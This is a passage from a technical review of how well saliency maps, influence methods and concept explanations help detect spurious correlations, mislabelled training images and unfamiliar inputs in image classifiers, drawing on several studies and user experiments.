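SSIM averages over the whole picture, so it can hide a small but important difference or exaggerate a large, unimportant one. Suppose two maps of an untagged knee are identical except for a bright patch in an empty corner of the spurious model's map, and the patch touches 6 percent of the SSIM windows. Even if those windows score zero, the average is 0.94. By the logic of the CCM, a score that high means nobody would notice the difference, although the patch might be the first thing a person saw. Now suppose both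 maps consist of fine speckle, arranged differently. Their SSIM could be close to zero even though both would look like the same grey haze.

Speckle may therefore explain some of the low scores. Guided Backpropagation would tend to score higher because its maps are cleaner and insensitive to the higher layers.

The blur results are hard to reconcile with the intended reading of the measure. Ten of the twelve CCM scores are lower for the blur than for the tag. Taken literally, this means that a user who knows about neither signal has a better chance of discovering the blur, which people can hardly see. Training on blurred backgrounds may have changed the maps more widely without making the cause easier to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that every method struggles with the blur on every measure.

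FAM, the false-alarm score, compares the same two models' maps on pictures that contain the signal. For the tag, FAM is higher than the CCM in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Adebayo and colleagues infer that the methods are more prone to raise false alarms than to warn of a defect when the signal is absent. But the scores also mean that adding the tag made the two models' maps more alike, although only one of the models relies on it. If the maps showed what each model relies on, adding the tag should have made the maps less alike.

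Rescaling could produce this effect. Software often scales the brightness of each map so that its brightest pixel is white. If a tag is the brightest thing in both maps, everything else becomes darker in both, and SSIM scores dark areas as similar.

### Training a classifier to do the engineer's job

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, responded to the earlier 2022 paper by replacing the similarity score with a prediction task. The engineer has to decide from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. Cardozo and colleagues gave this task to a second machine learning model, which I will call the detector to distinguish it from the image classifiers.

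They worked with two collections of simple computer-generated pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes, in which the image classifiers had to name a shape. The planted signals were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture. For each signal, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different starting weights, using 80 percent of the pictures.
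2. Set aside 30 models of each kind.
3. Draw pictures from a further 14 percent of the collection, pair each with one of the remaining 140 models at random, and compute the explanation.
4. Train the detector to tell from an explanation alone which kind of model produced it.
5. Test the detector on the 60 models set aside, using the last 6 percent of the pictures.

The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the share of correct answers in the final step. A detector that guesses scores 0.5. The detector learns from 70 normal models how much such models differ among themselves, which provides the missing baseline. It can't succeed on the unseen models by memorising the quirks of one pair.

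The idea behind the score comes from information theory. Let $X$ be an explanation and let $Y$ say whether its model is spurious, with both kinds equally common. If the detector $f$ outputs a probability for each kind, its average loss in bits is:

$$\ell(f) = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}} + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Y|X \,\big\|\, f(X)\big)\big]$$

The 1 is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The last term is the penalty for the detector's own errors in estimating the probabilities.

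Suppose the only difference is a bright corner, which appears in 90 percent of spurious models' maps and 10 percent of normal models' maps. The best possible detector is then right 90 percent of the time, and the divergence between the two sets of maps is 0.53 bits. Real detectors often fell short of the best possible one, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of the loss. An accuracy near 0.5 could therefore mean that the explanations contain no information or that the detector missed information that was there.

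### Heat maps made of noise

To compare their score with the older measures, Cardozo and colleagues constructed heat maps by hand for a task with hearts, ovals and a planted stripe. The ideal map for a spurious model highlights the stripe, or the place where the stripe should be if the picture belongs to the stripe's class but lacks one. The ideal map for a normal model highlights the shape. They also made a version with added noise and a version that was nothing but noise:

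| Constructed heat maps | EDS | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Pure noise | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The detector's accuracy falls to chance for maps of pure noise, as it should. The CCM hardly changes, from 0.991 for maps that differ exactly as a good method's would to 0.996 for maps that contain no information about the model.

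A difference in contrast could explain why this value is 0.996 when the 2022 finding was that two images of random noise score below 0.00023. Two unrelated patterns of equal mean brightness score about 0.01 if each has a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.996 if the standard deviation is 0.0013. The same speckle can therefore look like strong evidence of difference or of similarity, depending on its contrast, so CCMs from different studies are comparable only if the studies scaled their maps in the same way.

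### How well the detector read real heat maps

For real heat maps, Cardozo and colleagues used Integrated Gradients. They divided the results according to whether the picture contained the signal and whether it belonged to the class that carried the signal in training:

| Collection and signal | All pictures | Signal absent, signal's class | Signal absent, other classes | Signal present, signal's class | Signal present, other classes |
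|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% | 95.8% | 87.0% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 98.4% |

The 95 percent confidence intervals are within 4 percentage points, so all of these scores are above chance. The columns for pictures without the signal correspond to the engineer's situation with her untagged X-rays. On dSprites, the detector did much better when a picture without the signal belonged to the signal's class. For the engineer, that would mean looking at untagged X-rays of knees with grade 2 arthritis, but she has no way of knowing to choose that grade.

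The 3dshapes results are the clearest evidence that the maps can give warning of a spurious signal even when the CCM is high. With the planted square, the spurious and normal models' maps had a CCM of 0.828, which counts as high similarity on the 2022 scale, but the detector distinguished them every time.

### Heat maps against other kinds of explanation

Accuracy means the same thing for any input, so the score can also compare different kinds of explanation. Besides heat maps, Cardozo and colleagues tested influential examples and concept extraction. Influential examples are the training pictures that most affected a prediction, which they found with a method called TracInCP. Concept extraction uses a network's internal activity to tell whether the network has registered properties that people can name, such as a shape or a stripe.

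| Collection and signal | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Influential examples did best on dSprites and heat maps did best on 3dshapes, so neither is better in general. Cardozo and colleagues say concept extraction was consistently worst. That holds in five of the six rows, but for noise on dSprites, concept extraction scored slightly higher than heat maps, though the difference was within the margin of error.

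The ranking applies to automated detectors. They have far more data to use in a heat map, which has a number for every pixel, than in the output of concept extraction, which has only a few values. The ranking might be reversed for people, because a statement that the network has detected a stripe is much easier to interpret than a faint change across thousands of pixels.

### What the engineer could do with this information

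The experiment shows that explanations can contain information about a planted signal even when the signal is not in the picture, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to use that information. Each detector learned from explanations of 140 models that the researchers had labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all relied on the same signal as the models in the test. To build such a detector for the knee model, she would have to train dozens of models that rely on hospital tags. If she suspected the tag enough to do that, she could instead paste it onto some X-rays and see whether the predictions changed.

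A detector would be useful for unknown signals if it learned from squares and stripes and then recognised a model that relied on something else. The accuracies above don't measure this, because the signal was the same in training and testing.

It is also unclear what the detector picked up. With ideal heat maps, a picture that lacks the signal and belongs to another class should not help the detector tell a spurious model from a normal one, since both should highlight the shape. The detector scored 49 percent on such pictures, as expected. With real heat maps, it scored 59 to 69 percent on dSprites and at least 98 percent on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious correlation can affect how a model extracts features even for unrelated classes.

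The detector may have responded to a side effect of training on altered pictures, such as a change in the contrast or texture of the maps. If so, it might also flag a normal model whose training data differed in some harmless way. The normal models in the experiment differed from one another only in their starting weights, so they were much more uniform than the models an engineer is likely to receive.

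Even an accuracy of 80 percent would help only modestly if defective models are uncommon. If 10 of every 100 models rely on a spurious signal and the detector is right 80 percent of the time for both kinds, only 31 percent of the models it flags are defective. Checking more pictures would be of limited help, because errors caused by a peculiarity of one model would tend to recur in all its maps.

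The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays, and the researchers chose the strength of each signal to make the spurious models rely on it as much as possible. Saliency maps would probably show a hospital tag less clearly if the model also used real signs of arthritis.

Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't see the information their detector used. They note that the 3dshapes maps for unrelated classes show no obvious sign of a problem, though this is their own impression, which they did not test with participants. Their results therefore contradict the 2022 paper only if that paper concludes that the maps contain no trace of an unknown signal. The results are compatible with its more practical claim that a person looking at the maps won't find one.

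## Mislabelled training images and unfamiliar test images

A saliency map can highlight a hospital tag because the tag occupies part of the image. If a photograph of a bird is mislabelled "dog", its pixels are all correct, so the map has no faulty region to highlight. An unfamiliar test image has no faulty region either. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on both faults by comparing maps of the same image from different models.

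### Flipping a tenth of the labels

For the label test, they flipped 10 percent of the labels on their 8,600 training photographs of birds and dogs on ordinary backgrounds. The resulting network classified 88 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 94 percent for the same architecture trained on clean labels. For individual training photographs, they then compared the map from a network trained with the photograph's correct label to the map from a network trained with the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. They concluded that the methods might be ineffective for identifying mislabelled examples.

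The conclusion is plausible, but the test did not measure whether saliency maps help detect label errors. A developer who suspects such errors has one network and 8,600 photographs, and wants to know which 860 labels to correct. She can recognise a bird labelled "dog" without a map, so maps would help her only in choosing which photographs to check first. A test of this would rank the photographs by some property of their maps and count the wrong labels near the top.

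Like the Cause-for-Concern scores, the test lacked a baseline for retraining. It didn't measure how similar the maps are for two networks trained on identical labels, so we can't tell whether an SSIM of 0.75 reflects the changed label or only the retraining.

### Why the label hardly reaches the map

There was little reason to expect the maps to differ much. A saliency map depends on the picture and the trained weights, and the formula for the gradient map contains no label. The label can therefore affect the map only by changing the weights. For a network near the minimum of its training loss, changing the label of one example out of $n$ shifts the weights by roughly

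$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\Big[\nabla_\theta L(x, y_{\text{wrong}}) - \nabla_\theta L(x, y_{\text{right}})\Big]$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. With $n = 8{,}600$, the other photographs largely determine the weights.

A small shift can still change the answer for that one photograph, because large networks can memorise individual examples. If the 2020 network had learned none of the flipped labels, its predictions could have matched at most 90 percent of its training labels. They matched 93.2 percent according to the paper's main text and 94.2 percent in the appendix, so the network had learned at least about a third of the wrong labels. The two networks probably gave opposite answers for those photographs.

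The gradient map could fail to show even a reversal of the network's answer. The network has a single output $p$, which we can take to be the probability of "dog". The probability of "bird" is then $1-p$, and its gradient is $-\partial p/\partial x$, so the map for "bird" is the map for "dog" with every sign reversed. Adebayo and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, which makes the two maps identical.

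The training loss, by contrast, does depend on the label. Let $y$ be 1 for "dog" and 0 for "bird", and let $z$ be the score that the network converts into $p$. The gradient of the usual loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

Suppose that a network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of $p = 0.98$ of being a dog. The factor $p - y$ is −0.02 if the label is "dog" and 0.98 if it is "bird", which is 49 times as large in magnitude. The size of this factor reveals a wrong label, and methods designed to find label errors use it. But the factor is the same for every pixel, so it disappears when software takes absolute values and rescales the map for display.

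### Ranking by loss and confident learning

The simplest such method sorts the training pictures by loss, $-\log p(\text{given label})$, and a person then checks them, starting with the highest loss. In the example, the loss is 0.02 with the right label and 3.91 with the wrong one.

The ranking fails if the network has memorised the wrong labels. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, each to the wrong class to which a properly trained network assigned the highest probability. A network trained on the altered data matched 99.6 percent of its training labels, so it had learned at least 96 percent of the wrong ones. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 87.0 percent. A developer who looked only at the finished network's mistakes on its training data would have found almost none of the wrong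 labels.

Confident learning avoids this problem by using predictions for pictures that the network did not train on. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, recommend cross-validation, in which a developer divides the data into parts and gets the predictions for each part from a network trained on the others. The method then sets a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability of $j$ among the pictures labelled $j$:

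$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

A picture counts as a likely label error if a class other than its labelled one reaches its own probability threshold and is the most probable of the classes that reach theirs.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.7 for "bird". A picture labelled "dog" is a likely error if the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.75, because that exceeds 0.7. The same probability for "dog" isn't enough to make a picture labelled "bird" a likely error, because the network usually assigns a much higher probability to dogs. A single threshold for both classes would treat the two pictures alike.

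The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends on the true class and not on the particular picture. In ImageNet, for example, a leopard is more likely to have the label "jaguar" than "bathtub". Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method identifies in CIFAR-10 did not match well with the ones people would recognise.

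### Self-influence

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one input would change if a given training example had a different weight. Self-influence is an example's influence on its own loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains why mislabelled examples should have high self-influence. Leaving out an ordinary photograph of a dog makes little difference to the network's loss on it, because many similar photographs also train the network to predict "dog". If a bird is mislabelled "dog", the network would not predict that label without having trained on that image, because no similar images share the label.

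Pruthi and colleagues measure self-influence with a method called TracIn, which uses copies of the network saved during training. If $\theta_i$ are the weights of copy $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that point, the self-influence of example $(x, y)$ is

$$\sum_i \eta_i\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta L(x, y; \theta_i) \big\rVert^2$$

For the last layer of a network with one output, each gradient is the factor $p - y$ times the features that the layer receives. Suppose that two photographs of dogs have features of equal size, that one has the label "dog" and the other "bird", and that there are two saved copies with equal step sizes:

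| | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", early copy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "dog", final copy | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Loss, final copy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum of $(p-y)^2$ over both copies | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The final losses are equal because the network has memorised the wrong label, but the mislabelled photograph's self-influence is sixteen times as high. Most of this difference comes from the early copy, made before the network had memorised the label. The ordinary loss of that copy would also separate the photographs, at 1.61 for the mislabelled one and 0.22 for the other, so the advantage in this example comes from using an early copy rather than from measuring influence.

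On the altered CIFAR-10 data, TracIn placed more than 80 percent of the wrong labels in the first 20 percent of its ranking, so someone checking those 10,000 pictures would find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors. The influence function and another method that measures the effect of training examples placed less than half of the errors in the first 20 percent of their rankings.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried self-influence in the appendix to their 2020 paper. For 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set, or about 950 photographs. If this is the average position of a mislabelled example in the ranking, it is a good result, because a random order would give 50 percent, and a perfect ranking would give about 5 percent if a tenth of the labels were wrong.

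They give a standard error of 5.9, which is too large on this reading, because fifty shares between 0 and 100 percent with an average of 11 percent cannot have one above about 4.5 points. The figure may be a standard deviation. They call the result promising and say it needs much more testing. It can't be compared directly with the saliency result, because the SSIM between two maps doesn't measure how many photographs a developer would have to check.

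### Label errors in medical images and ImageNet

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, flipped 5 percent of the labels in four sets of medical images. Their method, ALED, uses the features in the network's last hidden layer, because they expect the final layer to be more prone to memorising wrong labels. It reduces the features to a few dimensions, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class in a way that resists outliers, and flags an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under the class on its label. These are the results for a pretrained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers:

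| Images | Errors found, confident learning | Errors found, ALED | Flags that were right, confident learning | Flags that were right, ALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42.3% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Blood cells | 28.9% | 90.7% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Retinas | 14.2% | 46.9% | 25.5% | 32.2% |
| Breast scans | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 28.6% |

In a set of 1,000 chest X-rays with 50 wrong labels, confident learning would find about 21 of them, and ALED would find about 42 but also raise about 8 false alarms. Both did badly on the breast scans, which had only 546 training images. In a separate test on chest X-rays with 10 percent wrong labels, removing the images ALED flagged and retraining cut the test error by 33.8 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for confident learning.

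ALED's advantage was smaller for networks trained from scratch, and the detection figures are averages of only three trials. Chaudhry and colleagues describe training a single model on each mislabelled dataset and don't mention cross-validation. If confident learning used predictions for images the model was trained on, memorisation could explain part of its low detection rate.

Randomly flipped labels may be easier to find than real mistakes, which often involve pictures that also confuse a network. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied real mistakes in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which people have relabelled twice. By the study's primary relabelling, 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong. The figure rises to 61 percent among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong. It is 58 percent among the same number of pictures selected for the lowest average confidence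 in the given label, a method close to ranking by loss.

Guo's figures can also be used to estimate the share of wrong labels that each filter catches. If a share $f$ of all pictures passes the filter, $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among those, and $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels overall, the filter catches a share $\theta f/\pi$ of the errors. The 66-classifier filter keeps 3.8 percent of the pictures, so it catches only 0.61 × 0.038/0.111, or about 21 percent, of the wrong labels. A developer who instead checked every picture that a single ResNet-50 gets wrong, a quarter of the set, would find about 63 percent of the wrong labels, but only 28 percent of the pictures checked would be mislabelled.

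These percentages depend on which relabelling is treated as correct. The two relabellings differ on 14 percent of the pictures, and under the second, 69 percent of the pictures on the 66-classifier list are mislabelled.

### Clothing shown to networks trained on something else

The comparison of clothing and digit networks, in which SSIM and rank correlation disagreed, was part of a wider test of unfamiliar inputs. Adebayo and colleagues also computed maps of the same Fashion-MNIST pictures with networks trained on birds and dogs and on ImageNet, and compared these with the clothing network's maps too. The table shows eight of the fifteen methods:

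| Method | SSIM, digits | SSIM, birds and dogs | SSIM, ImageNet | Rank correlation, digits | Rank correlation, birds and dogs | Rank correlation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
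| LIME | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| PatternNet | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Pattern Attribution | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

Across fifteen methods and three networks, 31 of the 45 SSIM values lie between 0.5 and 0.8, and 33 of the 45 rank correlations are within 0.1 of zero. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging such maps by eye could mislead people.

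The paper's text describes the similarity as particularly strong for the ImageNet network, but its table shows the opposite. That network has the lowest SSIM of the three for 12 of the 15 methods and the highest only for PatternNet. Its average over all the methods is 0.53, compared with 0.65 for the digit network and 0.67 for the network trained on birds and dogs. The claim may be based on the example maps, which cover only a few images.

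The lower values could be due to architecture, so they don't necessarily mean that training on ImageNet makes the maps more revealing. According to the main text, the ImageNet network was a VGG-16, while the others shared a smaller design. As with the flipped labels, there is no comparison between two networks both trained on the right data. Yona and Greenfeld's objection about handwritten digits also applies, since each Fashion-MNIST picture contains only a garment on a black background.

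Because of this similarity, someone who shows a shirt to a digit classifier may see a reasonable-looking map that highlights the shirt. The classifier's answer, such as a 3, is a more obvious warning, and participants in the 2020 study also relied mainly on the predicted labels. But wrong labels can be harder to recognise, especially when the new images differ only slightly from the training images.

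### Chest X-rays from a new hospital

A classifier used at another hospital receives this subtler kind of unfamiliar input. The images are still chest X-rays, but the patients, machines and procedures differ. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert collection) and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). They planted no faults and used reference labels to determine which of the models' answers were wrong. For the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays, these labels came from radiologists' consensus.

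Each model made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about twelve findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Between 47 and 66 percent of the positive decisions were false, depending on the model and hospital. The main question was whether a map could help separate true from false positives.

Chapagai and colleagues scored each map by its anatomical enrichment. This is the ratio that Clark and colleagues used for watermarks, applied to the chest and to positive attribution only. If the chest covers 55 percent of the picture and receives 88 percent of the positive attribution, the enrichment is 0.88/0.55 = 1.6. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 1, and a map that mainly highlights a tag in the corner would score below 1.

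They compared this score with the classifier's own confidence, measured by how far its probability $p$ lies from the threshold $t$ for a positive answer:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table gives each score's AUROC for separating true from false positives, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the change from adding enrichment to a detector that already uses the margin $m$ and the model's consistency between an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers fitted that detector on NIH patients and applied it unchanged at all three sites.

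| Model and site | Margin alone | Grad-CAM enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Vision transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Vision transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

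Enrichment never helped by a useful amount, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. Classifier confidence was a better guide, though still a modest one. Of the DenseNet's positive answers in Hanoi, 56.6 percent were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered that share to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3 percent.

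Both models' Grad-CAM maps changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the last layer, so the maps did depend on what the models had learned, and their failure must have another cause. A false positive can result from strong evidence for a condition in a patient who does not have it, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. In the DenseNet, the Grad-CAM values before negative ones are set to zero add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the answer lies, but contains no separate check on whether the answer is right.

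In Hanoi, enrichment alone gave some information about the DenseNet's errors, but adding it made the detector worse. The detector had learned from the NIH data to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error, because there they were associated with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence. In Hanoi, they were associated with fewer errors. LIME and SHAP maps, computed for up to 500 X-rays per site, also predicted errors no better than chance at NIH but better than chance in Hanoi.

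Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings at each hospital. The DenseNet's NIH maps had a median enrichment of 1.94 for an enlarged heart, compared with 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of positive answers for the two findings, and 80 percent are right for the heart but 20 percent for infiltration. If the heart maps always have the higher enrichment, the score separates true from false positives at 0.80, even if it cannot separate them within either finding. If the two percentages are swapped at another hospital, the result there is 0.20. Within single findings, the DenseNet's typical result was close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi.

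Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi did not clearly improve results for positive answers, but it helped find some conditions that the models had missed at the new hospitals, with gains of up to 0.052. A hospital with labelled cases could also use them to reset the thresholds, which the study suggests is more urgent. With the NIH thresholds, the DenseNet detected less than 1 percent of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, although it still ranked such cases well above most others.

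The NIH results are less certain than the others because software extracted those labels from written reports. Some of the "false" positives at NIH are probably real findings with a wrong label, in which case the model was right. Enrichment is also a coarse measure because a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung scores as well as one that highlights the right part. A radiologist might notice the difference, but the study had no human readers. Fewer than 3 percent of the DenseNet's positive answers had a map with enrichment below 1, so the study provides little evidence about a model that relies on a tag outside the chest.

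## What people do when shown the maps

A similarity score is only indirect evidence of what a person would notice in a saliency map. In both of their studies, Adebayo and colleagues also showed people maps and asked whether they would recommend the model. Participants often failed to reject a model that relied on a spurious signal, although in other experiments, maps helped people understand a biased classifier.

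### Fifty-four testers and a dog-breed classifier

For the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through the mailing list of a North American university. More than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning. Each participant acted as a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. After a short guide to ten dog breeds, they saw pictures of four dogs at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and gave a reason. They could choose the reason from a list of four or write their own.

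The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The model was a ResNet-50 in one of five conditions:

- a normal model, trained on ordinary photographs
- a spurious model, trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, and tested on pictures with the same backgrounds
- a model trained after the researchers had randomised all the labels
- a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights
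- a normal model tested on breeds that it had never seen

These are the ratings for the first three conditions:

| Model and statistic | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal, mean | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Spurious, mean | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |
| Random labels, median | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Random labels, mean | not reported | 1.31 | 1.94 |

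Participants clearly preferred the normal model to the spurious one, rating it 1.5 points higher on average with gradient maps and 1.8 points higher with SmoothGrad. Adebayo and colleagues put more weight on the spread of the ratings. Some participants still recommended the spurious model, and participants as a group rejected it less firmly than they did the other faulty models.

With Integrated Gradients, the spurious model had a slightly higher mean rating than the normal one. The researchers tested for differences between kinds of map within each condition, not between models, so this difference may be due to chance. Still, the ratings give no sign that these maps helped participants tell the two models apart. Participants also rated the normal model about a point lower with Integrated Gradients than with the other two methods, a significant difference. A map that is hard to read may therefore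 reduce people's trust in a sound model. In the same paper, Integrated Gradients scored highest on the strict background mask, so matching a mask well did not make a map useful to these participants.

The figures for random labels contain a mistake. If the median for SmoothGrad is 2, at least half the ratings were 2 or higher. No rating can be below 1, so the mean must be at least 1.5, but the paper gives 1.31. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients may be swapped. A swap would not affect the conclusion, because participants rejected the model with every kind of map.

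### Why only the spurious model tests the maps

A network trained on random labels for ten breeds should be right about one time in ten, so a tester who looks at four of its predictions will see 3.6 wrong ones on average. A network with a random last layer does no better, and a network trained on only ten breeds must misclassify any other breed. Participants could reject all three models without looking at the maps, and they mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason. The kind of map made no significant difference to the ratings of the network with the random last layer or the network tested on unfamiliar breeds.

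The spurious model's predictions were probably nearly all correct, because the test pictures had the backgrounds it had learned to use. Participants therefore needed a reason other than wrong predictions to reject it, and the maps could provide one. For each of the three methods, a majority said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. But the median rating with Integrated Gradients was 3, so some participants must have noticed something wrong with the map without rejecting the model.

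These results are also limited as evidence about label errors and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers randomised every label, unlike in the earlier test of label errors, so the study doesn't show whether people could detect errors that leave a model mostly accurate. The unfamiliar pictures showed other dog breeds, so participants could see that the predicted breed was wrong, but medical images from a new hospital may give no such visible clue.

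No group saw the predictions without maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed. The pictures themselves, such as a pug on a highway, may have made participants suspicious of the spurious model. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that similar pictures of dogs pasted onto bamboo forests look artificial and make it easy to suspect the background.

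The rating also reflects both whether testers think the model relies on the background and whether they think that makes it unfit to sell. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A tester in the 2020 study might likewise have understood the map but decided that customers only needed correct predictions. A rating of 3 or 4 therefore doesn't prove that the map failed to reveal the fault.

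Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on the model's predictions because the images were of dogs. Most people can tell a Chihuahua from a Saint Bernard, especially after a short guide to the breeds. It is unclear what they would do with knee X-rays, where they could not tell whether a prediction was right.

### Blinded and warned participants

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues again asked people to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5, this time with a control group. They randomly assigned 200 participants to two groups and told one group about possible spurious signals. The other group was blinded, meaning they weren't told which signals might be present.

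Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: a SmoothGrad map, a ranking of training images by influence functions, or TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images.

The table gives all the median ratings. A dagger marks results the paper reports as statistically significant. For each condition, the researchers compared each explanation's mean rating with the control group's.

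| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Influence functions | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 when they saw none. Adebayo and colleagues accept that this difference is significant but conclude that none of the explanations led these participants to reject the model conclusively. Among warned participants, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected the model, giving it a median rating of 2.

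A useful explanation should lower people's rating of a spurious model without lowering their rating of a sound one. Blinded participants with influence functions gave both the normal and the spurious model a 3, so their rating of the spurious model is no evidence that they had found the fault. Blinded participants with SmoothGrad gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious model a 3, which is at least a difference in the right direction.

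Warned participants with SmoothGrad also gave median ratings of 4 to the normal model and 3 to the spurious one, while those with TCAV gave 3 and 2. TCAV users leaned towards rejecting the spurious model, but their medians were one point apart, the same as for SmoothGrad users. The warned control group rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, giving it a 4 and the normal model a 3.

Medians of whole-number ratings are too coarse to settle the comparison. If 13 people in a group of 25 give a rating of 4 and the rest give a 3, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if one of the 13 changes to a 3. The average can also change a good deal while the median stays the same. For example, blinded participants with SmoothGrad gave the normal model the same median rating as the controls did, although the paper marks their result as significant.

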